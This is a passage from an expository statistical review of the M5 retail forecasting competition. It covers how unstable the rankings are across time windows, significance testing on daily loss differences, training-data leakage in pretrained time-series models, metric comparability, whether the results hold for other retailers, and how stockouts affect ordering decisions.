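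Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that a ranking over 28 days is very unlikely to hold in other periods. The negative correlation between the two fortnights is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they tested only the 50 best entries. An entry with a poor first fortnight could reach the top 50 only if its second fortnight was good, which pushes the correlation down. In the invented field of 900, scores from the two fortnights have a correlation of 0.67 across the whole field but −0.18 among the best 50. Yet the published scores of those 50 would have a correlation of 0.44 with their scores in a new 28-day window. Selection was stricter in the Accuracy track, with 50 entries out of 5,507, so the effect there could be stronger.

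Hewamalage and colleagues acknowledge that the two fortnights also differ in how far ahead the entrants were forecasting. Their figures show that the order within the top 50 is fragile, but not that skill was irrelevant in the wider field.

A more direct test is to run the same forecasting code on other months. In *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, Ma and Fildes (2021) reran the Accuracy winner's code on five consecutive windows and compared it with three LightGBM models of their own. The direct model forecasts all 28 days from information available at the start. The recursive model forecasts one day at a time and uses each forecast as an input for the next. Both forecast single items and add them up. The department model forecasts the 70 store-department totals and divides them among the items according to recent sales.

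| Window in 2016 | Accuracy winner | Direct model | Recursive model | Department model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 28 February | 0.617 | 0.680 | 0.597 | 0.534 |
| 29 February to 27 March | 0.632 | 0.683 | 0.669 | 0.631 |
| 28 March to 24 April | 0.518 | 0.515 | 0.658 | 0.509 |
| 25 April to 22 May | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.477 | 0.576 |
| 23 May to 19 June (evaluation) | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.660 | 0.567 |
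| Average WRMSSE | 0.584 | 0.608 | 0.612 | 0.563 |

In the evaluation window, the direct model beat the recursive model by 0.150 and scored slightly better than the winner. In the window four weeks earlier, it lost to the recursive model by 0.175. Over all five windows, the average difference between the two is only 0.004, with a 95% interval of roughly ±0.18. The department model beat the winner's code in every window except the evaluation window, which decided the prizes, although its margin in March was only 0.001.

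The fourth-placed Accuracy team had seen similar swings in its own tests. Its method scored between 0.509 and 0.656 in the four earlier windows and 0.535 in the evaluation window, and the team was surprised to finish so high. Ma and Fildes call the final rankings "somewhat of a lottery".

For single items (aggregation level 12), the recursive model beat the direct one in all five windows, by an average of 0.017 (95% interval about 0.006 to 0.029). Five windows were therefore enough to separate the two models on single items, but they gave almost no evidence about which was better overall.

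Ma and Fildes trace the difference to errors that items have in common. Suppose the 30,490 item forecasts have errors with equal variance, and each pair of errors has correlation *r*. The variance of the error in total sales is then

30,490 × (variance of one error) × (1 + 30,489 × *r*).

The last factor is 31.5 if *r* is 0.001 and 62 if *r* is 0.002. That increase in *r* raises the typical error in total sales by 40% without changing the accuracy of the item forecasts. Models trained to minimise item errors do not account for these correlations, which change from month to month with the weather and other shared influences.

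This mechanism would also affect Uncertainty entrants who centred their quantiles for totals on summed item forecasts. De Rezende and colleagues avoided it at aggregation levels 1 to 9 by fitting each total separately. However, a separate forecast of a total can also be more or less accurate by chance in a given month.

Analysts can refit Uncertainty entries with published code at earlier starting dates and score their forecasts for the months that follow. These scores call for some caution because the teams had access to most of those months while designing and tuning their methods. The other published entries have forecasts for only one month, and a statistical test can't make up for the lack of a second.

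### Millions of losses from four weeks

An entry's WSPL summarises 10,795,680 pinball losses, which are not independent. An unexpectedly busy Saturday affects thousands of items at once, and those sales are counted again in the department, store and state totals. If the differences in loss between two entries had a correlation of only 0.01 between any two item-store series, all 30,490 series would provide about as much information about the average difference as 100 independent ones.

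Comparing two entries by day is safer. For each day, the analyst calculates both entries' weighted scaled pinball loss (WSPL) over all the series and subtracts one from the other. The average of the 28 differences is exactly the difference in the entries' official WSPL scores, because the official score is a plain average over days. This doesn't hold for the Accuracy score, which takes a square root for each series. The R code from Mcompetitions makes the calculation easier.

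The next table contains invented differences between two entries, in thousandths of WSPL. Positive numbers mean that Entry A did better.

| Week | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 18 | 11 | 13 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | −6 | −9 | −4 | −7 | −2 | 1 | −8 | −5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 3 | 6 |

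Entry A leads by 0.005, the same as the real gap between the winner and the runner-up. It did better on 22 of the 28 days, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Good and bad days come in runs, so each day adds little to the evidence from the day before.

The Diebold–Mariano test, a standard way to compare two forecasters, allows for this. It divides the average difference by a standard error that includes the covariance between nearby days. With covariances up to six days apart, one common version of the formula is

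(standard error)² = [*c*(0) + 2 × ∑ (1 − *k*/7) × *c*(*k*)] / 28, for *k* from 1 to 6,

where *c*(0) is the variance of the daily differences and *c*(*k*) is the covariance between differences *k* days apart. Here *c*(0) is 50 and the whole expression in square brackets is 197, so the 28 days are worth only about seven independent ones. The test statistic is 5/2.65 = 1.88, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

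A block bootstrap accounts for the runs by resampling whole weeks. The analyst repeatedly draws four weeks at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. Four weeks give only 256 possible draws, so the analyst can list them all. Entry B is ahead in 13 of them, or 5%.

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval for Entry A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Days treated as independent | 0.0014 | 0.002 to 0.008 |
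| Diebold–Mariano test | 0.0027 | −0.0002 to 0.010 |
| Bootstrap of whole weeks | 0.0032 | −0.002 to 0.011 |
| *t* interval from the four weekly averages | 0.0037 | −0.007 to 0.017 |

The last interval is the widest because it allows for the uncertainty in estimating spread from only four numbers. It is probably the most reliable of the four intervals if the weeks are roughly independent. The Diebold–Mariano test and the bootstrap both rely on many observations and tend to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few.

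When weekly differences vary this much, four weeks of data could establish a lead of about 0.012, but a lead of 0.005 would take about eleven weeks. The difference between two real entries may vary less from week to week. An analyst can check this in the published files, and should report the interval along with the difference.

Even a correct interval covers only the variation within the window. If an entrant's totals were too high for the entire month, the results would be similar on all 28 days, and the interval would be misleadingly narrow. The ranking of Ma and Fildes's direct and recursive models reversed between consecutive windows, and a test on either window alone might well have found the difference significant.

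Comparing many entries at once creates another problem, because some pairs will differ significantly by chance. The 50 published entries form 1,225 pairs, so about 61 would differ significantly at the 5% level even if all the entries were equally good. *The M3 Competition* (2005) introduced a method for handling this, multiple comparisons with the best, to forecasting competitions. It ranks the forecasting methods on every series, averages the ranks, and tests which averages differ significantly from the best one.

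The M5 organisers applied this test to the Uncertainty track. De Rezende and colleagues report that their entry, third by average rank, did not differ significantly from the entries ranked second and fourth. The standard version of the test treats the series as independent. With 50 entries and 42,840 series, two entries would differ significantly if their average ranks were more than about 0.4 places apart. If the series carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the threshold would be about 8 places. Significant differences found by this test therefore need more caution than the non-significant results for the third-ranked entry.

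### Prizes and risky forecasts

Submitting the true quantiles gives the lowest expected loss, but Kolassa points out that entrants who want a prize care little whether they finish 20th or 50th, and a more variable forecast gives them a chance of reaching the top ten. He calls submitting such a forecast overfitting to the leaderboard, thinks entrants probably do it unconsciously, and credits Ma and Fildes with first analysing it.

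In a made-up example, a prize requires a WSPL of 0.158 or less. A careful entrant has an expected score of 0.165, with a standard deviation of 0.003 due to luck. A bolder entrant has a worse expected score, 0.170, but a standard deviation of 0.010. The careful entrant wins a prize about 1% of the time and the bolder one about 12%. If both kinds are common, the top places will contain many bold forecasts that happened to be right.

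Entrants could make such a bet by raising or lowering all their forecasts by a few per cent. Some teams did use multipliers, known on Kaggle as "magic numbers", including the teams in second and fifth place in the Accuracy track. Hewamalage and colleagues tested how much a multiplier can matter by scaling each of the 50 best Accuracy entries by the multiplier that minimised its error in the evaluation window. The new ranking had a rank correlation with the old one of 0.98 at aggregation level 12, but 0.62 at level 1, which is total sales. So a good part of the ranking on total sales came from how well each team guessed the overall amount sold that month.

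The competition rules limited some kinds of overfitting. Teams could make up to five submissions a day to the public leaderboard, or about 450 in total. Makridakis and colleagues advised teams to use that leaderboard to assess their methods, not to tune settings. Tuning to it gave no direct advantage in the final ranking, which used a different period. Teams also could not submit several sets of forecasts for the final ranking and keep the best.

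Forecasting experts disagree about the role of luck. Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022) surveyed 17 experts and interviewed seven for *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*. When they asked why every M competition has a different winner, 44% of the written answers mentioned the dataset and 19% mentioned random or other elements. One interviewee thought the top three or four M5 methods were so close that chance could have produced a different winner. Another saw no real difference between first, fifth and tenth place. These are opinions from a small group, and the interviews focused mainly on the Accuracy track.

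Kolassa argues that repeated strong performance should increase trust in a method, and that overfitting alone can't explain the consistent success of boosted trees. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* supports him with a review of six contests before M5, in which boosted trees and neural networks both performed strongly. Luck might explain a single win, but it is unlikely to put the same family of methods near the top repeatedly.

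The popularity of boosted trees could still explain part of this record, but it doesn't affect Ma and Fildes's comparison over five windows. In every window, their recursive LightGBM model had 9% to 11% lower error at aggregation level 12 than a regression model fitted to each series separately. The regression used no past sales as inputs, so the advantage doesn't come from the trees alone, but it shows that the success of the whole approach on single items wasn't an accident of one month. Hewamalage and colleagues consider the detailed ranking unreliable, but they also expect broad conclusions about families of methods such as decision trees to hold.

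### Shared code, and why an entry is not a method

The 50 published entries were not developed independently, because teams could copy features, validation schemes and whole models from one another. Makridakis and colleagues count about 650 public notebooks of code and 600 discussion topics on Kaggle for the Accuracy track, which ran on the same data. If 20 entries started from the same notebook, their success is closer to one piece of evidence for its approach than to 20.

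Shared code also makes the entries' luck more alike. Suppose luck contributes a standard deviation of 0.006 to each of two entries' scores. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of 0.0085 if their luck is independent, but only 0.0027 if it has a correlation of 0.9. Comparing two similar entries is therefore more precise than comparing two unrelated ones, which is another reason to use paired daily differences. However, the actual differences between similar entries are likely to be small too, and a whole group of them can be lucky together.

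An entry combines a model with many other choices. Because the leading teams left their tree software unmodified, Januschowski and colleagues conclude that features, tuning and the blending of models determined the ranking. An entry's use of LightGBM is therefore a poor guide to where it would finish, as the Accuracy winner's six component models illustrate. All six used LightGBM and differed only in how they divided the data (by store, by store and category, or by store and department) and in whether they forecast recursively. When Ma and Fildes reran them on the evaluation window, their errors ranged from 0.525 to 0.667, and their blend scored 0.518.

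Some entries also relied on human judgement. De Rezende and colleagues used their supply chain experience to set calendar multipliers, and write that adapting the approach needs an expert. In the Accuracy track, the second-placed team forecast the larger totals with a neural network, compared them with the sums of its item forecasts, and adjusted the item forecasts by eye for each day. Ma and Fildes tested that kind of network on total sales and found an error of 0.344 in the evaluation window, compared with 0.188 for their direct LightGBM model. The adjustments may have improved the team's forecasts that month, but there is little reason to credit the network for the team's rank.

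To learn about a method, an analyst has to change one part of an entry and keep the rest. The published code makes this possible for the winning teams' entries. Januschowski and colleagues came close to such a test when they added a new way of producing quantiles to the Accuracy winner's point forecasts. They grouped past cases for which the model had made similar forecasts, and used the quantiles of actual sales within each group. At aggregation level 12, the average quantile loss was 0.356, compared with 0.336 to 0.361 for the five leading Uncertainty entries. The loss at the median was within their range, but at probability levels 0.975 and 0.995 it was higher than for all five. The point forecasts were good enough to compete in the Uncertainty track, and the weakness was probably in the step that turned them into high quantiles.

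## Testing a new method against the M5 entries

Anyone can still forecast the evaluation window and compare the result with the 50 published entries, since the sales, weights and submissions are public. The comparison is fair only if the new method has the same information and the same task as the entrants. Many later results don't meet this condition, usually because they cover only single items, forecast a shorter period or use a different score.

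### A procedure for late entries

1. Remove all sales after day 1,941 (22 May 2016) from the data. Keep the prices and calendar for the evaluation window, which entrants also had.
2. Choose the model and its settings by forecasting earlier 28-day windows. Leave the latest of these windows out of every decision, so that it can serve as a rehearsal.
3. Write down the final settings and the comparisons to report.
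4. Forecast all nine quantiles for all 42,840 series and all 28 days, starting from the end of day 1,941.
5. Load the evaluation sales, check the scoring code by reproducing one official score, and score the new forecasts once.
6. Compare the losses with those of the published entries, series by series and day by day.

Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, followed similar rules when they compared forecasting models on data from four retailers, including Walmart's M5 data. They wrote their plan before running the models, chose settings on early windows, and scored the models on held-out later windows.

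Evaluation sales can leak into a forecast unnoticed. For example, a feature such as an item's average sales may include the evaluation days if the analyst calculates it from the full file. A recursive model, which forecasts each day from the previous day's sales, can use actual sales only for the first day of the window and must use its own forecasts after that. Iyer and Dabbeeru avoided the problem in their LightGBM models by using only sales lagged by at least the forecast horizon.

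Entrants in 2020 could in principle have looked up the weather of June 2016. Januschowski and colleagues report that most successful teams used no outside data, so a late entry should also use none, or report results with and without it.

Comparing two methods series by series shows which series account for one method's lead. The series for all Walmart sales has a weight of 1/12, so lowering its scaled loss by 0.05 lowers the WSPL by 0.004. That is most of the gap between the winner and the runner-up, and a good guess about one month's total sales could produce it.

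### Checking the dates

Iyer and Dabbeeru report a WRMSSE, the Accuracy track's measure of point forecast error, of 0.551 for LightGBM on the last 28 days of their M5 data. They call this the competition's evaluation period, but it must be the validation window, 25 April to 22 May, because their data end in May 2016 and they didn't load the organisers' file with the final 28 days. Ma and Fildes reran the Accuracy winner's code on the validation window and got 0.634, so LightGBM's error is 13% lower. It would appear 6% higher if compared with the 0.520 that the winner scored in the evaluation window.

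The two studies share three windows, covering 29 February to 22 May 2016. One of the newer models is a "world model", a neural network that keeps a state for each item and updates it using planned prices and promotions.

| Method | Average WRMSSE over the three windows |
|---|---|
| Department model of Ma and Fildes (2021) | 0.572 |
| Average of the world model and LightGBM (2026) | 0.587 |
| Accuracy winner's code (2020) | 0.595 |
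| World model alone (2026) | 0.595 |
| LightGBM alone (2026) | 0.618 |

The best of these methods dates from 2021. The studies used separate scoring code and may have weighted the series slightly differently, so gaps in score of about 0.01 mean little. Still, the newer models have no clear advantage over the competition code here.

### What later researchers know

Matching the winner's WSPL of 0.154 today would be less impressive than achieving it in 2020, because the evaluation sales and the winning methods have been public since the contest. A researcher who starts from winning code inherits choices that, among hundreds or thousands of attempts, did well in this particular window.

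Researchers can also try many versions and publish the best. Suppose that all versions of a method are equally good over many windows, and that luck in a single window moves each score by a standard deviation of 0.006, as in the earlier invented example. The best version will then look better than it is by the following amounts, on average:

| Versions tried | Luck independent between versions | Luck has a correlation of 0.9 |
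|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

The last column is more realistic because versions of one method usually resemble one another. Even in that column, 100 attempts produce an apparent gain as large as the winner's lead over the runner-up.

Failed attempts are worth reporting because a single setting can determine how good a method looks. DeepAR did poorly on single items with its default distribution, but with a negative binomial it did about as well as the second-best of the five leading entries. Januschowski and colleagues published both results. A reader who saw only the better one would think that DeepAR performs well without adjustment.

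Iyer and Dabbeeru measured how well gains from choosing settings carry over to another window. They made 1,029 runs on nine data sets and kept 23 changes. The correlation between gains on the windows used to choose settings and gains on a held-out window was 0.29 for the world model but only 0.05 for LightGBM. LightGBM's final settings improved its scores on those windows in all nine data sets, but in five they did worse than its starting settings on the held-out window. A late M5 result tuned on the evaluation window could likewise lose its advantage on another window.

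### Ziel's linear models

Ziel forecast the sales of individual items in individual stores with a linear model for each parameter of a distribution. A negative binomial distribution, for instance, has one equation for its mean and another for its spread. The inputs include the item's recent sales, average sales of similar items, sales a year earlier, and the day of the week. To keep the calculations manageable, Ziel sorted the items into 100 groups and fitted each group separately on two years of data.

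Ziel tried seven distributions and used the Hannan–Quinn criterion to choose one for each group. The criterion is

−2 × log-likelihood + 2 × *k* × ln(ln *n*),

where *k* is the number of fitted parameters and *n* the number of observations. The lowest value wins. A typical group has 28 items, or about 204,000 observations over ten stores and two years, so an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by about 2.5 to be worth including. The choice uses only training data, as a fair late test requires.

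| Distribution | Average quantile loss | Improvement over ARIMA | Share of items for which the criterion chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial | 0.2105 | 8.4% | 35.5% |
| Poisson | 0.2112 | 8.1% | 0.1% |
| Generalised Poisson | 0.2116 | 7.9% | 29.2% |
| Poisson with extra zeros | 0.2220 | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| Waring (a long-tailed count distribution) | 0.2386 | −3.8% | 29.6% |
| Chosen by the criterion | 0.2058 | 10.5% | |

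The criterion never selected the other two distributions, the geometric and double Poisson. The Waring distribution does worse than ARIMA when applied to every item, but the criterion selected it for almost 30% of them, and the combined result was the best. According to Ziel, the best competition entries achieved an improvement of around 12% at this aggregation level, so 10.5% looks very close.

However, Ziel's model forecasts one day ahead. Its inputs include sales from the day before the one being forecast, and Ziel describes no step that extends it to 28 days. Entrants had to forecast all 28 days at the start of the window, so the 10.5% and the 12% probably refer to different tasks.

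How much this helped depends on how quickly sales levels change. With simple exponential smoothing, the variance of the forecast error *h* days ahead is

*σ*² × (1 + (*h* − 1) × *α*²),

where *σ*² is the variance one day ahead and *α* is the weight on the latest sales. If *α* is 0.05, the average loss over 28 days is only about 2% higher than the loss one day ahead. If *α* is 0.2, it is about 23% higher, which is more than twice Ziel's lead over ARIMA. The smaller figure is probably closer for most slow sellers, because one more day of sales reveals little about them.

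The scores also differ from the official ones, with ARIMA's loss at 0.2299 in Ziel's test and about 0.30 in the official scores at aggregation level 12. A percentage improvement can depend on the days and weights used, so the two percentages may not be comparable even if the horizons were the same. On the other hand, Ziel left out prices, SNAP days and holidays, which a full entry could have used.

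Simulating sales day by day, as de Rezende and colleagues did, would extend the model to 28 days. Ziel's result is good evidence for choosing the distribution item by item, but we can't tell where the model would have ranked until someone extends it this way and applies the official weights.

### Turning the Accuracy winner into quantile forecasts

Januschowski and colleagues started from the Accuracy winner's 28-day forecast. Their method, the Level Set Forecaster, works with any point forecast. It groups past cases by their forecasts, merging neighbouring groups until each has enough cases. It then takes the quantiles for a new forecast from the actual sales in the matching group.

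Suppose the model forecasts 1.2 units, and the matching group contains 200 past cases:

| Units sold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 72 | 62 | 36 | 17 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The four lowest M5 quantiles are then 0, the median is 1, the next two are 2, and the highest two are 4 and 5. Because the method uses actual sales, zeros remain exactly zero. Methods that add past errors to a point forecast can fail to preserve them. Iyer and Dabbeeru used such a method on M5, and their forecasts of whether an item would sell had a Brier score of about 0.33. Using the share of zero-sale days in each item's past year gave a much better score of 0.195.

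With an average quantile loss of 0.356 at aggregation level 12, the Level Set Forecaster would rank fourth if added to the five leading Uncertainty entries. The two highest probability levels, 0.975 and 0.995, account for 39% of its gap to the winner but only 8% of the winner's loss. In the example, only one of the 200 cases lies above the 0.995 quantile. The group also mixes steady items with erratic ones that happened to have the same forecast, so both get the same upper quantiles. If the cases come from the trees' training data, past forecasts will fit them too well and the quantiles will be too close together.

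The converted entry would not necessarily have finished fourth in the competition. Januschowski and colleagues warn that their loss ranks the leading entries differently from the official ranking. The official runner-up, for instance, is only fourth of the five. They also scored only single items in single stores, which carry 1/12 of the official weight. Grouping past cases would be harder for total sales, since that series has only 1,941 days and sales grew over the period.

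The point forecasts also had an advantage, because the Accuracy winner was chosen for doing well in the same evaluation window. This matters little for single items, where rankings are fairly stable over time. If someone extended the conversion to the totals, part of the score could be due to the Accuracy winner's luck in that window.

### Pretrained models and leaked sales

Pretrained time-series models are neural networks that learn from large collections of series and can then forecast a new one without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. If the collection includes the M5 evaluation window, however, the model has been trained on the same sales it is being tested on. Even without memorising individual items, it could learn roughly how much the stores sold in June 2016 and so improve its forecasts of the totals, which carry most of the official weight.

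Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *When, Not How Much*, checked the documentation of twelve pretrained models for the sources of their training data.

| What the documentation discloses about M5 | Models |
|---|---|
| Excluded, or missing from a full list of sources | Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt, Sundial, TimesFM-3, TiRex, Toto-2.0 |
| Included | Moirai-2.0, Moirai-MoE, TimeMoE, Timer, TimesFM-2.5 |
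| Not enough information | Moirai-1.1 |

Including M5 in the training collection can be fair, since entrants also trained on sales up to day 1,941. It depends on whether the collection contains the 28 days after that. Developers who exclude M5 can still gain an advantage by comparing versions of a model on it and releasing the one that scores best.

Iyer and Dabbeeru tested some of these models on four 28-day windows from November 2015 to February 2016. The scores are WRMSSEs averaged over all twelve aggregation levels.

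| Model | WRMSSE |
|---|---|
| LightGBM, trained on M5 | 0.697 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.964 |
| Timestral | 0.988 |
| Last season's sales repeated | 1.146 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 1.184 |

TimesFM 2.5's training data may have included these months, which could only have improved its forecasts, but they were still much worse than LightGBM's. Adding the planned prices and events as inputs to TimesFM didn't help on M5 (0.982).

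Pretrained models have poor WRMSSEs partly because many of them give the median as their point forecast. Schoess and von Wangenheim explain that the median is zero whenever the chance of a sale is below 50%. Thousands of these zeros add up to totals that are far too low. Iyer and Dabbeeru therefore used the mean forecast from TimesFM. In the Uncertainty track, a median of zero would be correct for these items, and forecasters submit separate quantiles for the totals, so the models' poor WRMSSEs don't show how well they would do there.

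A newer model did much better on the Accuracy measure. *AME-TS* (2026) presents a model pretrained on data that excluded M5, and reports its errors before and after fine-tuning (additional training on M5 sales). The averages for aggregation levels 1 to 9 in this table are derived from the reported scores.

| Forecast | Levels 1 to 9 | Level 10 | Level 11 | Level 12 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
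| Accuracy winner | 0.385 | 0.966 | 0.929 | 0.884 | 0.520 |
| AME-TS, zero-shot | 0.531 | 0.851 | 0.860 | 0.867 | 0.613 |
| AME-TS, fine-tuned | 0.419 | 0.754 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.506 |

The fine-tuned model, which used only past sales and the day of the week, beats the winner overall because its errors on items are much lower. Its 13% improvement at aggregation level 12 is surprisingly large, since Ma and Fildes found a difference of only 0.017 between two good LightGBM models at that level. The model's training also minimised absolute errors, which favours forecasts of the median, while the WRMSSE favours forecasts of the mean. Nixtla's evaluator can load the winner's published forecasts, and rescoring them with the same code would show whether the two sets of scores are comparable.

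Other studies use M5 for different tasks, and none reports a WSPL to compare with the winner's 0.154. Schoess and von Wangenheim tested how well models could rank the next 64 days by the chance that an item would sell, using data that ended before the evaluation window. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, the best point forecast beat a simple reference, such as the item's weekly pattern, by only 0.013. *Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling* (2025) uses M5 as its main training data and reports squared and absolute errors. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) includes monthly, weekly and daily M5 tasks, all for single items in single stores.

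### Why other quantile losses are not comparable

Papers on pretrained models often report a weighted quantile loss, which is twice the total pinball loss divided by total units sold. It uses the same pinball loss as the WSPL but weights the items differently, so the two measures can rank the same forecasts for the same days in opposite orders.

Suppose one item sells ten units a day at $1, with an average day-to-day change of 4 units, and another sells one unit a day at $10, with an average day-to-day change of 1 unit. The two items have equal dollar weights.

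| | Forecaster C | Forecaster D |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss, cheap item | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Pinball loss, expensive item | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Weighted quantile loss | 0.236 | 0.225 |
| Scaled loss with M5 weights | 0.275 | 0.290 |

Forecaster D wins on the weighted quantile loss because the cheap item sells more units. Forecaster C wins under the M5 rule.

Forecasting monthly instead of daily sales changes the loss even more. If an item's daily sales follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of one unit, a perfect median forecast has an expected weighted quantile loss of 0.74. For the item's total over 28 independent days, the expected loss is 0.15, because high and low days partly cancel out. The monthly task in the instruction-conditioned model's benchmark also covers twelve months of sales, while M5 entrants forecast four weeks.

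Even a daily test on all 30,490 item-store series leaves out the other 12,350 series, which carry 11/12 of the weight in the WSPL. Its results can be compared with the published entries at aggregation level 12 if the analyst rescores those entries with the same loss on the same days. A pretrained model that outputs a fixed set of quantiles may lack some of the nine M5 probability levels, in which case the analyst should choose a rule for filling in the missing quantiles before seeing the evaluation sales.

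### Newer test data

Newer data can reduce the risk of leakage. Schoess and von Wangenheim used daily purchases by about 5,000 Amazon customers from January 2018 to August 2024. Nine of their twelve models are documented as not trained on this source, and none is documented as trained on it. But each series is one customer's spending, so the data have no stores or departments to forecast. No method ranked the days much better than chance, so the data are poorly suited to telling good forecasters from bad ones.

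Iyer and Dabbeeru added sales from the Ecuadorian grocer Corporación Favorita, which run to August 2017, to guard against methods that suit M5 too closely. They had not developed their models on these data. The Favorita data are less useful for testing pretrained models, since seven of the twelve have Favorita among their disclosed training sources.

Testing a method on sales that have not happened yet would rule out leakage. The M6 competition worked this way with financial assets, collecting each round of forecasts before the prices were known.

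## Whether the ranking carries over to other retailers and to stock decisions

The M5 ranking comes from ten stores of one retailer, and the score doesn't account for how a store would use the forecasts. Walmart's sales histories resemble those of two other grocers, but Walmart runs fewer promotions than most retailers, so its sales are probably easier to forecast. The ranking carries over less well to stock decisions. In one simulation with the published M5 forecasts, a more accurate forecast didn't change the stock order in 80% of cases.

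### Sales patterns at other retailers

Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, compared the 30,490 item-store series with sales at two other grocers. Corporación Favorita's data cover 54 stores in Ecuador from 2013 to 2017. The other data cover a Greek supermarket chain's warehouses from April 2018 to May 2020, which includes the first Covid-19 lockdown. Both companies use promotions and discounts to drive sales, whereas Walmart keeps its prices low.

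The comparison used numerical features of each series, such as its share of days without sales. Theodorou and colleagues started with 836 features, calculated each one on daily, weekly and monthly sales, and kept the 42 that best distinguished the series without duplicating one another. They then drew a map that places series with similar features close together, and divided it into 900 squares. A square with series from another retailer but none from M5 represents a pattern missing from the M5 data.

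| Retailer | Squares with its series but no M5 series | Share of its series in those squares | Intermittent | Lumpy | Smooth | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart (M5) | | | 73% | 17% | 7% | 3% |
| Greek chain | 0.7% | 0.4% | 30% | 42% | 11% | 18% |
| Corporación Favorita | 5.6% | 2.5% | 25% | 31% | 23% | 21% |

Theodorou and colleagues conclude that the data sets differ only slightly. The M5 data cover nearly every pattern, but one M5 series is enough for a pattern to count as covered. The mix of items differs much more. Smooth and erratic items, which sell on most days, make up 44% of Favorita's series and only 10% of Walmart's. Because a ranking averages over series, a different mix could change the order of the entrants even if the M5 data contain every pattern. An analyst can test this by scoring the published entries separately for each demand type and weighting the results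 by each type's share of another retailer's series.

More than half of the 42 features are Fourier coefficients, each of which describes the strength or timing of sales cycles at one frequency. They have no obvious connection with how hard a series is to forecast. A second comparison using eight simpler features, including trend, seasonality and intermittency, gave similar results. But the study didn't test any M5 method on the other retailers' sales, which would directly test whether the ranking holds. *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021), which Makridakis co-wrote, rates the diversity and representativeness of M5 as only "moderate".

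### Promotions

Kolassa suspects that Walmart's pricing policy explains why so few teams beat exponential smoothing in the Accuracy track. Most retailers rely on promotions, which vary in length, price, display and conditions. These promotions affect the spread of sales as well as the average. In his example of a bottled water at one European store, the promotions with the largest price cuts did not sell the most.

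Kolassa's evidence is his experience with retailers and a chart of two products, so it can't show how much harder promotions make forecasting. It does point to a gap in the comparison of series by Theodorou and colleagues, who deliberately left out information such as promotion plans. A promotion looks like any other spike in a sales history, and predicting the next one depends on knowing the plan. Two retailers with similar histories can therefore still differ in how predictable their sales are.

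The M5 data are a poor test of methods for promotions. They include weekly average prices and the SNAP days, which Makridakis and colleagues say serve as promotions. When the organisers added promotion and event information to an exponential smoothing benchmark, its error on total sales fell by 25.5%, but its error on single items in single stores rose by 0.2%. At a retailer with frequent promotions, this information would probably improve the item forecasts too. The winning and sixth-placed Uncertainty entries used no prices, so they might do worse there relative to entries that did.

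### VN1, a contest with online sellers

The VN1 competition of 2024 gives some evidence from another kind of retailer. More than 250 individuals and teams forecast 13 weeks of sales for over 15,000 combinations of item and location at several online sellers. Nicolas Vandeput, who ran the contest, describes the results in the journal Foresight (2025). The score was

(sum of absolute errors + absolute value of the summed errors) / total sales,

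so a forecaster who was consistently too high or too low paid twice.

| Entry or benchmark | Score |
|---|---|
| Winner | 46.4% |
| 10th place | 50.6% |
| Naive forecast (last week's sales repeated) | 50.7% |
| 12-week moving average | 80.5% |

Only ten VN1 entries beat the naive forecast. An eleventh tied with it after rounding, and the 12th-place entrant had submitted the naive forecast. In the M5 Accuracy track, 48% of teams beat the naive benchmark. Vandeput attributes the VN1 result to timing. The training data ended on 1 January, so a moving average included the busy weeks before Christmas and was far too high for January to March. He thinks the naive forecast would have done much worse a few weeks later.

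Eight of the ten VN1 entries that beat the naive forecast used LightGBM, often combined with other models. The winners blended it with a seasonal ARIMA model and a seasonal index. This supports the view that boosted trees also work well outside Walmart, although Vandeput notes that entrants shared code and probably adopted whatever worked early on. VN1 provides less evidence about the Uncertainty ranking, because entrants submitted only point forecasts. Like M5, it had no stock data.

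### Sales are not demand

Demand is what customers would buy if the shelf were always full. Sales are the smaller of demand and available stock, so an empty shelf appears in the M5 data as zero sales, and the data has no stock levels to show which zeros are stockouts. Lokad, whose team placed sixth, says forecasting these stockouts was the team's hardest technical problem. A stockout can also raise another item's sales if customers buy it as a substitute.

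A correct sales quantile can be too low to use for ordering, because a store can't sell more than it stocks. Suppose daily demand for an item follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of three units, and the store starts every day with four. The 0.975 quantile of demand is 7, but the 0.975 quantile of sales is 4. A forecaster who submits 4 has the best possible expected score. A manager who stocks up to that forecast will run short on 18% of days, although a true 0.975 quantile of demand would be exceeded on at most 2.5%. The manager won't see the mistake in new sales data either, since sales will still never exceed four.

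Lower quantiles of sales can also be below those of demand. If the same item is out of stock on a random quarter of days and has plenty of stock on the rest, its median sales are two units a day, while its median demand is three.

### Why a quantile is the right order quantity

Even with perfect knowledge of demand, a store has to decide how much to order. In the simplest version, known as the newsvendor problem, it orders once for a single period and can't carry leftovers forward. Each unit of unmet demand costs *b*, and each surplus unit costs *h*. Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, write the cost of ordering *Q* units when demand is *D* as

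*h* × max(*Q* − *D*, 0) + *b* × max(*D* − *Q*, 0).

This is *b* + *h* times the pinball loss of *Q* at probability level

*p* = *b*/(*b* + *h*).

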